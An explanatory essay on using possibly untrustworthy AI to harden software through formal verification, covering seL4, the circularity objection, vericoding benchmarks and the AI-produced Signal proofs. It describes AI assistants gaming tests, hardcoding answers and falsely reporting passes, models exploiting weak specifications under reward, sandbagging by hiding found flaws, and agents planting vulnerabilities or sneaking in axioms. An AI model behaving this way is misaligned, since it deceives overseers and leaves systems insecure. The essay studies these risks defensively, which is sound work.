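# Hardening the world with AI labour that may not be trustworthy

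## What hardening the world requires, and the objection that it is circular

Hardening means making software, hardware and infrastructure resistant to attack. Engineers have long done this to defend against criminals and foreign intelligence services, and some researchers now propose it as a defence against dangerous AI. A hostile AI would act on the world largely through other people's computers. If it cannot break into them, it has fewer ways to get money, copy itself or hurt anyone. *AI for AI safety* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, lists better cybersecurity as one of several ways to harden the wider world, along with monitoring for rogue AI, tools that detect manipulation, and countermeasures to biological weapons. The work is too large for human engineers, so most versions of the plan give much of it to AI labour, meaning AI systems that write code, proofs and patches.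 Those systems may themselves be untrustworthy, so critics can fairly ask whether the plan is circular.

Hardening differs from two better-known approaches to the same danger, alignment and AI control. Alignment research tries to produce AI whose aims are those its developers intend. AI control is a set of safeguards meant to keep an AI's work safe even if the AI is misaligned and tries to cause harm. Both apply to a particular AI in the hands of a particular developer, whereas hardening changes the AI's surroundings and so offers protection whoever built the AI. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on a paper from the research institute RAND, calls this the approach's great advantage, because a careless or malicious person can strip the safeguards from an openly released model but not the defences from everyone else's computers. The commentary also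 acknowledges that secure software would not stop an AI that invented a new kind of weapon, and that the world's decision-makers would have to agree to do the work.

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, which Google Research dates to 2017, is an early statement of the strategy. They wrote that "trustworthy cybersecurity is a prerequisite" for their proposals to reduce the risks from advanced nanotechnology and from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they meant AI that exceeds human ability at every intellectual task. They argue that even if the first AGI were perfectly confined, knowledge of how to build such systems would spread, and somebody would build one and release it. The only limits on it would then be the rules that other systems enforce, and those rules would be only as secure as the computers they run on. The world would therefore have to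 be safe against cyberattack before it could be safe against AGI.

### Five jobs

Hardening the world involves five jobs: writing specifications, proving code correct, rewriting code, finding and repairing flaws, and monitoring live systems. These jobs require different skills and give a dishonest worker different ways to cheat.

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must and must not do. The specification for a program that sorts lists is short, because it only has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, in increasing order. A hospital's records system needs a long specification, and somebody has to decide what to include in it.

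Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, with a machine checking the proof. A proof covers every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) contrasts the coverage of proofs with that of testing, code review and AI bug detectors. People write these proofs in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq. Many proof assistants contain a proof kernel (unrelated to an operating system kernel), a small program that checks every step. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

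*Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* explains why proving that software meets even a modest specification provides a surprising amount of security. Take an internet service whose specification requires only that it output positive numbers. If an attacker could make the service run code of their choosing, they could make it output zero. But the proof establishes that the service never outputs zero on any input, including hostile ones. So the attacker cannot run such code, even though the specification doesn't mention code injection. The defender therefore doesn't have to list the attacks, and the proof may exclude some that nobody has invented yet. But the defender does have to include everything that matters in the top-level specification. The essay's example of something people forget is a secret that leaks through the timing of a program's answers.

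Rewriting code is mostly about memory safety, a guarantee that a program cannot read or write memory it shouldn't. The older languages C and C++ don't provide this guarantee. In the classic attack, a user enters more text than the programmer set aside room for, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. If that memory holds instructions, the attacker can replace them with new ones. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most errors of this kind. The Atlantic Council's *Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States Part 2 Scaling* (2026) treats memory-safe languages as a first step for critical companies that cannot yet afford formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include verification. MIT's *Memory safety is at a tipping point* reports an estimate that full adoption of memory-safe languages will probably take decades. It also describes a programme at DARPA, the US military's research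 agency, to build AI tools that translate old C code into Rust automatically.

That leaves a very large amount of software that nobody will prove correct or rewrite soon. Somebody has to search it for flaws, patch them, and watch the software while it runs. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for AI defences that constantly monitor for new attacks and quickly repair flaws before an adversary gets in. An AI needs some access to a live system to watch it, but only the code and a proof assistant to write a proof.

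### Why human engineers cannot do it alone

The best evidence on how much work this takes comes from seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that runs with full privileges and that all the software above it depends on. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Andronick and colleagues reported a machine-checked proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C meet an abstract specification. The proof is 200,000 lines of Isabelle and took about 20 person-years. It was worth having because verification found 144 defects in the code, in addition to the 16 already found through use and early porting. Many were simple mistakes, such as typos or misread specifications, that could still crash the kernel or open a security hole.

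In the blog post *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) calculates 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work for every line of code. At that rate, proofs for the 100 million lines that IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) proposes rewriting with AI would take about 230,000 person-years. Kleppmann estimates that "maybe a few hundred" people in the world can write such proofs, but calls this a wild guess. If there were 500 of them working on nothing else, they would need about 460 years.

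In one respect, this straight-line extrapolation from one small kernel overstates the labour needed. About 9 of the 20 person-years went into languages, tools and libraries that later projects can reuse, and the seL4 team thought it could verify a similar kernel in about 6. At that rate, the 100 million lines would need about 69,000 person-years, which would still take the 500 experts almost 140 years.

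Other things push the figure up. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counted only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines as verified, because the proof left out the code that starts the machine. The team also designed its kernel with the proof in mind, and hardly anybody designed ordinary software that way. Changes add further work, and commercial software changes all the time. One new feature altered less than 5 per cent of the seL4 code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke assumptions on which other proofs relied. The 230,000 is a rough number, but any plausible correction leaves it far beyond the available workforce.

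Specifications take much less work than proofs. The seL4 team wrote its abstract specification in about four person-months, under 2 per cent of the time the proof took. At the same rate, specifying 100 million lines would take about 3,800 person-years, which a large government programme could conceivably pay for. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the people who specified seL4 worked beside the kernel's designers. For a thirty-year-old billing system, there may be nobody left who knows what it is supposed to do.

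*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, makes the standard case for using AI to do this work. Verifying software took enormous labour and few engineers could use the tools, but AI coding agents could make it practical at scale. Even *Funding formal methods for the cyberpocalypse*, which proposes training more people, would train them to direct AI at the task. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a trial in which the verification company and its partner, Math, Inc., set out to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux code with AI help. The code performs the opening exchange of WireGuard, a widely used protocol for encrypted connections. At the seL4 rate, verifying it would take one expert nearly three years.

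Cheaper proofs would not remove every obstacle. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists missing tools, cost, and organisations' reluctance to adopt verified code. AI mainly affects cost. In 2017, Peterson and colleagues thought adoption was the harder problem. They said engineers had known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but a security mechanism that costs as little as 3 per cent more than an insecure one is unlikely to spread.

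### What a proof leaves to trust

Every security claim has a trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for the claim to hold but that nobody checked in establishing it. For the 2009 proof, Klein and colleagues list the compiler (the program that turns C into machine instructions), some 600 lines of hand-written assembly code, the hardware, and the code that boots the machine. The list should also include the proof kernel inside Isabelle and the specification. The seL4 team remarked that a cynic could say the proof only shows that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification.

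The list can get shorter. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, also proved that the machine code matches the C, so that a faulty compiler could no longer invalidate the result, and that the kernel enforces its own access rules. The second proof tests the specification against something its readers care about. Hardware is still on the list. Peterson and colleagues point out that a manufacturer could build a backdoor into a chip, and that no proof about software would defend against it. As a remedy, they describe engineers laying out an openly published processor design at random on reprogrammable chips, so that no backdoor built in beforehand could work on most copies. This would reduce performance by at least a factor of ten, and they did not expect anyone to adopt it.

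So verification always requires some trust, but it lets people trust a few things they can study for years instead of a large body of code that no one can read in full.

### The objection in premises

The circularity objection, put as an argument, runs as follows.

1. The world needs hardening because AI may be untrustworthy.
2. At the scale the world needs, only capable AI can do the hardening.
3. An untrustworthy AI can spoil the work it does.
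4. So hardening depends on trustworthy AI, and the whole reason for hardening was that there may not be any.

Carlsmith raises a version of this worry in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*. Carlsmith expects that hardening the world against superintelligence will need safe access to superhuman labour, and warns that AI helpers "might intentionally leave vulnerabilities".

The seL4 arithmetic supports premise 2, and both theory and everyday evidence support premise 3. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that AI coding assistants sometimes alter or avoid the tests they are supposed to pass, write the expected answers directly into the code, or claim that tests have passed when they have not. This shows that AI work can look finished and be wrong, even if none of it is sabotage, in which an AI deliberately spoils its own work, for example by planting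 a flaw. An AI that wanted to plant a flaw would presumably hide it better.

Several defence plans are open to this objection. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* asks whether "intent-aligned" defensive AI can hold off hostile AI, so it assumes that the defenders are aligned. *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* raises the possibility that scheming models would sabotage the security measures it describes, but explicitly sets this aside and assumes the models can be trusted. That assumption is reasonable in a post about the threat from human insiders, but it would make the argument circular if the measures were meant to defend against one's own AI.

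The argument has a gap, though. Premise 3 is that an untrustworthy AI *can* spoil the work, but the conclusion follows only if the AI can do so without anyone finding out before the damage is done. Employers can manage with workers who could cheat them because cheating is easy to notice in some kinds of work. Most of the disagreement about AI labour is over which kinds of work those are.

### Which premise each reply denies

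One reply disputes premise 1. The case for hardening requires only that some AI, somewhere, is hostile or in hostile hands, not that every AI is suspect. A developer with good grounds to trust its own model could use it to defend against other people's models without circularity. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) takes roughly this position, treating the AI that speeds up attacks as a resource for defence too. The reply is sound, but it makes a large concession, which is that hardening has to come after alignment has succeeded at least once. Hardening then can't help a developer who is unsure about the only capable model it has.

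Peterson and colleagues deny premise 2, that only capable AI can do the job. They argue that security that rests on a proof does not depend on how clever the attacker is, so people could build secure systems before AGI arrives and those systems would stay secure afterwards. They even suggest that people could have reached this level of security before machine intelligence got as far as it had in 2017. The RAND paper that the commentary on hardening against takeover discusses also denies premise 2, but on the grounds that many safeguards already in use might keep out even an arbitrarily intelligent AI. The commentary replies that human attackers have already beaten several of these safeguards. For example, the Stuxnet computer worm crossed an air gap, the physical separation of a machine from any network.

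Peterson and colleagues are right about what is possible, and seL4 is their best example. But seL4 has fewer than ten thousand lines of code, and their own pessimism about adoption is a reason to doubt that people would have secured everything else in time.

Kleppmann denies premise 3, that an untrustworthy AI can spoil the work. He argues that it does not matter if an AI writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and make the AI try again. He has error in mind more than malice, but his argument applies to both, because the checker rejects an invalid step whatever the reason for it. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is strong enough to help greatly but too weak to disempower humanity. This is also relevant to premise 3, because a weaker AI is less able to carry out sabotage that people would miss.

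Kleppmann's reply is the most promising of these because it requires neither an aligned AI nor many experts, but it covers only one of the five jobs. Kleppmann himself says the difficulty will move to the specification, since people will still need to know that the property the AI proved is the one they cared about. He imagines AI helping to write specifications too, and considers the risk of losing something in translation manageable. That may be true of honest mistakes, but it is much less clear if the AI is dishonest, because a subtly weak specification would still come with a valid proof.

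### Three questions inside the word "trust"

"Trustworthy" can mean that an AI worker's output is correct, that it gave its full effort, or that it behaved safely while working. The objection does not distinguish between these meanings. When an electrician rewires a house, for example, an inspector can test the wiring afterwards, but the test will not reveal whether the electrician looked behind every wall for old damage, or whether he copied the front-door key while he was there.

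A proof checker can verify that code is correct relative to a specification. If the AI writing the proof is lazy, security hardly suffers, because the missing proof is visible and the result is delay. In the search for flaws, effort matters more than correctness. An engineer can often confirm a reported flaw by triggering it, so a false report does little harm. But if an AI reports nothing, the code may be clean, or the AI may be sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability) by keeping quiet about a flaw it found, and nothing in its output shows which is true. The same problem arises when an AI monitoring a live system raises no alarm.

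Flawless work does not show that an AI behaved safely while producing it. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, attackers hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a popular piece of software that links company applications with AI models, in March 2026. Some companies had given their AI coding assistants broad permission to install software, and the assistants downloaded and ran the tampered version on their own. The assistants need not have been hostile to let an attacker in, and they could have done so even while writing flawless patches.

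AI control mainly addresses this last problem, by limiting what an AI worker can reach and monitoring what it does. Verification can also help. *AI Security Priorities* proposes proofs that an agent can operate only within approved systems and that limits on copying data out of those systems hold. Somebody would have to write and check these proofs before giving the agent access, and the software that confines an AI worker has far less code than the software the worker is there to harden.

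## The 2023 proposal to accept proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

Before Kleppmann, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, centred a plan for controlling AGI on the idea that a checker makes the author of a proof irrelevant. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro is a researcher at Beneficial AI Research. They propose using a powerful AI's work even if nobody can tell whether the AI is aligned, as long as each piece comes with a proof, because a machine can validate the proofs "independent of the alignment status of the AGIs which generated them". If they are right, premise 3 of the circularity objection fails for any work that an AI can deliver with a proof.

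In 1998 the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it behaves as it should. The recipient checks the proof before running the program, so they don't need to trust the sender. The original applications covered modest properties such as type safety, which rules out treating one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the method to much more demanding properties, because machine learning can discover proofs too complex for people to write.

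### From specification to deployment

The work starts with a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of it, with AI helping them to leave nothing out. The AI then writes the code and a proof that the code meets the specification. They say it is often better to produce the two together, partly because the AI can then choose code that is easier to prove correct. A checker, which the AI is not allowed to write, then examines the proof. Finally, the program is deployed on hardware and operating systems that will not run it unless its proof passes.

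One of their examples is a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials. They think a formal specification for this would be quite easy to write. The requirement is easy to state in English, but a formal version has to define "enter" and "valid", and both are hard to define. If any correct password counts as valid, a thief can get in with a stolen one, and if "enter" only means logging in, the specification allows a server to leak its memory to strangers in an error message. Experts are slow at this kind of translation even when nobody is trying to mislead them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes a team of mathematicians who needed a month to put the statement of one theorem into Lean.

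As with Kleppmann's version, a dishonest AI could still do harm through a weak specification. It could do this without lying, by not mentioning a requirement that people have forgotten. So the plan still needs people who can judge a specification without relying on the AI's opinion of it.

The code can run without the AI that wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the software people finally deploy will generally not be a neural network, because neural networks are too messy inside to verify. In *Provably Safe AI*, a conference talk, Tegmark (2025) gave the example of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio working out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station. People would ask him to write the program, and then they would verify it, rather than have him fly the rocket himself.

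Hardening already works this way, because a mail server is ordinary code whether a person or an AI writes it. Using the arrangement to control AGI is much harder, since somebody would have to turn what a neural network knows into ordinary code. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that an AI may need to reach the level of AGI before it can convert its own knowledge this way, and that some researchers think this would be too late. They hope that other AI systems could instead extract the knowledge by studying the network from outside.

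### Why checking takes less trust than finding

A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. If a proof has 40 steps with two choices at each, a blind search has about a trillion candidates to check. Correctly guessing the halfway point first reduces this to two 20-step searches, with about two million candidates in total. Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to be good at guessing such halfway points, much as a programmer splits a large program into parts and has an argument for why each part works.

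Checking a proof requires no guesses. The 2023 proposal cites a checker for Metamath, a system for writing mathematical proofs, that is 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the length of the proof. In his talk, Tegmark compared finding and checking a proof to looking for a needle in a haystack, where the search is long but anyone can recognise the needle.

The same difference appears in many security tools, which turn a question into a list of conditions and check whether they can all hold at once. If the conditions describe a successful break-in and cannot all hold, no break-in of that kind is possible. When the conditions can all hold, the tool can display values that satisfy them, and anyone can confirm the answer. When they cannot, no such values exist, so the tool needs to supply a certificate, which is evidence that lets a simple checker confirm the answer without anyone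 having to trust whoever produced it.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. Let x and y each be either true or false, and consider four conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

With two unknowns, anyone can try all four combinations and see that each one breaks a condition, but 300 unknowns have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. A certificate avoids the need to try every combination. In the two-unknown example, it adds two lines to the list, each with a hint naming the earlier lines to look at.

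| New line | Hint | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| 5. x | 1, 2 | Supposes that x is false. Line 1 then forces y to be true, and line 2 fails. So x must be true. |
| 6. Contradiction | 5, 3, 4 | Line 5 makes x true. Line 3 then forces y to be true, and line 4 fails. No values are left. |

The checker reads the lines in the order the hint gives and confirms that each one forces a value, until one fails. It never decides what to try next. Suppose a dishonest AI wants to pass off a possible break-in as impossible. If we remove line 4, the other three conditions hold when x and y are both true. The AI can still add line 5, which still follows, but it cannot justify line 6. No line fails, so the checker will reject any hint the AI writes. Greater intelligence does not help, because there is no valid hint to find.

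A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim. It may still reject a true claim, for instance because the certificate is badly written, but the defender then loses only time.

Not every program verifier is built like this, a difference Tegmark didn't mention when he told his audience that 300 lines of Python were enough. That figure is for Metamath, but the success rates in the same talk are for Dafny, Verus and Lean. Lean has a proof kernel. Verus, which verifies Rust programs, does not check proofs itself. As Philipp explains, it translates the program and its specification into queries for a large solver called z3, and accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" every time. Users therefore have to trust the translation and the solver, and z3 has had dozens of soundness bugs. Dafny relies on the same type of solver. An untrustworthy AI could look for those bugs instead of a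 proof, and even small purpose-built checkers sometimes contain them.

### How often AI succeeds

Tegmark reported that AI could write both the code and the proof for 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust (with Verus) and 27 per cent in Lean. The numbers come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote. "Vericoding" is the paper's word for producing verified code from a formal specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, a typical one being for a function that takes two strings of binary digits and returns their sum as a string. On most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the error messages after every failure. A script rejected answers that used known tricks, such as a command that makes the checker assume what the model was supposed to prove.

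The headline figures count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. No single model solved as many, and all of them did poorly at arithmetic on very large numbers, which is common in cryptography.

| System | Solved by any of nine models | Best single model | Large-number arithmetic, any of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 48.4% |
| Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 4.8% |
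| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 12.9% |

The combined figure is a fair measure for hardening, because a defender can give one task to nine models and keep any answer that passes the checker, without trusting any of the models. But the ranking is awkward, because AI did best in Dafny, where users have to trust a large solver, and worst in Lean, where they can rely on a kernel.

Another of Tegmark's figures overstates the trend. He said that success on an easier job, proving that existing code meets its specification, had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. But the 68 per cent was one model's score, while the 96 per cent was again a combined score. The best single model in the later test reached 89 per cent. *AxDafny* (2026) reports that a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro has since reached 92.7 per cent on the same 782 programs.

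A more serious reservation is that some of the proofs established something other than what people originally meant. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful answers by hand and found this problem in roughly a quarter of them. About 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had specifications that someone, usually an AI, had translated badly from another source. Where a specification was weak, the models tended to give trivial solutions, which were correct for the task as written.

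Training can make this worse. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes an experiment that rewarded models when their Dafny programs passed the verifier. The success rate rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, partly because models learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the problems. After the vulnerable tasks were removed, a second round of training, which let the models retry after errors, raised the rate from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent. Hostility isn't needed to explain the exploits, because the models were rewarded for passing the verifier and a weak specification was the easiest way to pass.

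Scores have risen a lot since 2025, and much of the rise comes from the software around the models. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* repeats the benchmark on 423 of its Lean tasks. In the original set-up, with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 per cent, only slightly more than GPT-5's 22.5 per cent. When it could reason, build on its earlier attempts and search Lean's library, it solved 60.3 per cent. The run cost an estimated $65, or about 15 cents a task. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports a similar rise, from 15 to 55 per cent, on one of the collections in the benchmark. Even so, GPT-5.4 solved only 19.4 per cent of the large-number tasks.

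In October 2026, scores on the test were close to the maximum. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) tried recent models on 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench, a set of 500 software verification tasks in Lean. General-purpose coding agents without special tools solved between 93 and 100 of them. Results still depended on the software running the model, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 100 tasks in one agent program and only 67 in another. The study did not run the other 400 tasks, so the near-perfect score may not hold for the full set.

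Most of the 2025 tasks call for a single function and fewer than 100 lines of code, so these numbers don't show what share of the world's software AI can now verify. In *AlgoVeri* (2026), which uses classical algorithms, Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3 per cent of tasks in Dafny and 7.8 per cent in Lean, and did worst on advanced data structures and graph algorithms. Newer models would surely do better, but the drop shows how much a score depends on the choice of task.

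*Vero* (2026) tests agents on building whole verified repositories, and counts a repository as solved only if the agent proves every specification. Partial credit would reward agents for the easy parts, and a missing proof may mean that the code is wrong. Requiring every proof is the right standard for security, because an attacker needs only one flaw. Tegmark's group has taken on a full-scale case, the Signal messaging app.

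### Objections from outside the computer

Tegmark and Omohundro want to use proofs for far more than securing software. They imagine terrorists who use AI to design and release a virus, and claim that provable systems could stop them at every stage. The design program would not output a dangerous sequence, the DNA synthesis machine would not make it, and the drones would not fly. They also call proof the only path to controllable AGI. They argue that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way. This may be right when no proof exists, but usually a proof just hasn't been found or is too long to write down, and in those cases the system may still be safe.

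Andrew Dickson criticised these larger ambitions in 2024. His main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols rather than to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, its engineers had used formal tools to rule out certain errors in the landing software, but they had no proof that the rover would land. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect code would leave the other four fifths unchanged.

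Proofs about living things are even harder. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effect on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. An exact model would also need exact starting data. A team at Google took years to map a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes.

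Omohundro agreed with most of the points but drew a different conclusion. He replied that engineers have working models of bridges and gears and know where those models apply, so a proof assistant could confirm that an AI's bridge follows the rules human engineers already use. Another participant answered that those rules work because the designer wants the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and still build one that collapsed. This is the better argument, and it matters for every kind of AI labour, because an AI worker could likewise meet a specification while defeating its purpose. Omohundro conceded that present engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, and took this as a reason to write stricter rules and prove more.

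His proposal for DNA was more modest. The machine would make only sequences that carried a digital signature from a government database or a review committee, so it would not have to judge whether a sequence is dangerous. Secure hardware would enforce the rule and erase its keys if anyone tampered with it. The proof would then establish only that the machine obeys the database or committee, which could approve a dangerous sequence by mistake.

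When someone asked whether he thought one could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely, Omohundro said his focus was on protecting infrastructure from attack by AI. He wanted software without security holes, cryptography that no mathematical attack could break, hardware that leaks no signals, and firm limits on the computing power an AI can use and on its ability to copy itself. He also wanted social institutions that resist manipulation, which brings back the modelling problem that the rest of the list avoids. The questioner called this only a useful supplement to alignment, because a hostile AI could build its own equipment out of sight. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem.

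### What the objections mean for software

Most of Dickson's argument does not apply to software hardening, as he says himself. He recommends further work on verifying code, including the code that may soon run power plants and water treatment works. A program is already a system of symbols, so nobody has to approximate it, and its starting data are usually known exactly. There are small exceptions, such as the state in which seL4's unverified start-up code leaves the machine.

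Another participant drew a distinction that explains why hardening is the easier goal. It is feasible, at least in principle, to prove that a program will keep behaving as its owner wants whatever an attacker sends it. Hardening requires this kind of proof from each owner, about a system the owner controls. Proving that an AI is safe to release would mean proving that it will never harm anything else, such as a database server elsewhere on the internet with an undiscovered flaw, so the proof would need to cover every system the AI might ever reach.

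Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs long before it could help with models and specifications, and the scores since then fit that forecast. Such a delay would be a much smaller problem for software than for biology, because specifications take far less work than proofs, as seL4 showed.

A more relevant worry is whether the method can scale. A participant who knew chip design pointed out that engineers prove only the smaller parts of a processor correct and test the rest by simulation. In one published case, a computer took seven and a half hours to prove a single division circuit correct. Omohundro replied that such tools rely heavily on brute-force search, whereas an AI could start from the engineers' own reasons for believing that the design works. He also noted that a proof is just as valid if it took a long time to find. The second point is plainly right, but whether the first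 holds depends on results for whole programs.

Dickson's remaining objection partly applies to software. He asks how anyone can know that the machine on the desk is the one in the proof. Owners can compare the program they run, bit by bit, with the one in the proof, but customers who use a service over a network cannot. Chips are also hard to inspect. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves describe an attack in which someone hides a tiny capacitor in a processor, and a rare instruction charges it until it opens a back door.

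Even a chip that nobody has tampered with can violate the assumptions of a proof about software. Omohundro's example is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads the same memory cells so often that neighbouring bits flip, which can expose cryptographic keys. A proof that treats memory as a perfect store of ones and zeros does not rule out this attack. He suggests modelling the electrical effect as well, and having AI rewrite programs so that they provably never read memory in patterns that could flip bits.

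Cryptography has a similar gap in its mathematics. Much of it depends on functions that are easy to compute but very hard to reverse, and nobody has proved that such functions exist. Omohundro would add an axiom that these functions exist, as cryptographers do. A proof that encryption code is secure would then hold only if the axiom is true, and a sufficiently capable AI might be the first to discover that it is false.

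## Verifying Signal's encryption code with AI agents

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents had proved several security properties of the encryption code behind Signal, a messaging app. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol, so a flaw in it could expose very many conversations. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) introduced AlphaProof Code, the system that produced the proofs. The project tries out much of what Tegmark and Omohundro proposed, except that people had already written the code and the AI only had to prove properties of it.

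The work took four weeks, but Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that the researchers acknowledged the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code. That earlier work was part of Signal Shot, a public project that began in April 2026. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, describes the project as a joint effort with Signal and Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation to verify the protocol and its Rust implementation.

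DeepMind's researchers say that such a task has historically taken expert teams years, but nobody has measured how much of the time saved was due to the agents rather than the head start. A smaller project used AI to verify the Move programming language's borrow checker, a component that rejects unsafe references to memory. This took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI, a more modest saving of about three quarters.

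### What the agents proved

Before two people can exchange encrypted messages, their phones need a shared secret that nobody watching the network can work out. Signal creates one with a method called PQXDH, which works even if the recipient is offline, because the recipient's phone has already left the necessary key material on a server. Each message then uses a new key, and nobody can work backwards from a later key to an earlier one, so a thief who steals a key cannot use it to read earlier messages. The phones also mix in fresh secrets during the conversation, which locks out a thief who had access only briefly. Signal's current mechanism for changing keys, the Triple Ratchet, includes a component meant to withstand quantum computers.

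Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the proofs cover both PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet. They establish that messages stay confidential, that the parties are who they claim to be, and that some key thefts do only limited damage. Each property holds only under certain conditions. The protocol cannot lock out an attacker who keeps access to the phone and continues to read the new secrets. PQXDH protects confidentiality against a future quantum computer, but the way it verifies identity still depends on an older assumption that such a computer might break.

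Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the team first settled the scope and wrote instructions for different kinds of agent, including specification writers, proof workers and orchestrators. Agents running Gemini 4 Carbon then described a computer in Lean, including its processor instructions, registers, memory and system calls, and how Linux runs a program. The team and its agents turned to Signal only after this was done. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that researchers worked with a mix of AI models to translate Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and that human experts reviewed every one. The agents then wrote the proofs.

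About 1.2 million lines of Lean deal with why the protocol's way of exchanging keys protects the messages. Another 5.3 million, over four fifths of the proof, deal with whether the program carries out the protocol correctly, which is where the researchers say real vulnerabilities are often hidden. Together they make up the 6.5 million lines that most reports give. The total is uncertain because the summary of DeepMind's own post gives only "over three million", but the amount that people have to trust does not depend on it.

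### Why the target was a compiled program

Signal's programmers write the library, libsignal, in Rust. A proof about the Rust code would leave the compiler in the trusted computing base, as the first seL4 proof did. DeepMind's team instead started from the compiled program for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set that most phones use. If the compiler had introduced an error that broke one of the specified properties, no valid proof of that property would exist, so people can rely on the proof without knowing anything about the compiler.

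Another reason, according to Tom's Hardware, is that the method can be reused. Programs in C, Rust and many other languages all compile to the same set of processor instructions, so one description of the processor can work for all of them. This matters for hardening because so much old software is in C.

However, verifying the compiled program instead of the Rust code makes the proof much more tedious. Rust code has named variables, and the language provides memory safety. In the compiled program, a list of keys is just a range of addresses, and the prover has to show that nothing else writes there. This probably explains much of the 5.3 million lines. A human team would have good reason to avoid such work, but it suits agents because Lean can reject their mistakes automatically.

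A proof about compiled code also applies only to that exact code. When Signal's programmers change a line or update the compiler, the instructions change and somebody has to repair the proof, as the seL4 team had to. DeepMind's four weeks were for a single version. For a library that changes often, the effort of keeping the proof up to date will matter more than the effort of producing the first one.

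### How much is left to trust

No one can read 6.5 million lines of proof, so confidence in them has to come from Lean's kernel. The kernel is also software, and Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. DeepMind's researchers said they would release the specification and the proof, which would let a sceptic run the proof through more than one kernel without trusting Google or its agents.

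Lean's kernel checks only that a theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the file. An agent with access to those files could weaken a definition, or add the hardest step as an axiom, and Lean would still accept the result. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* describes a procedure that guards against this without relying on an AI to judge whether the proof is honest. The agent works in an isolated copy, an audit lists the axioms its proof relies on, and acceptance applies only to the version that passed. For some tasks, a separate program also makes an independent comparison.

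According to Libnanews, the Signal proof rests on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specification and the description of the machine. The proof has 6.5 million checked lines, so there is about one trusted line for every 250 checked ones.

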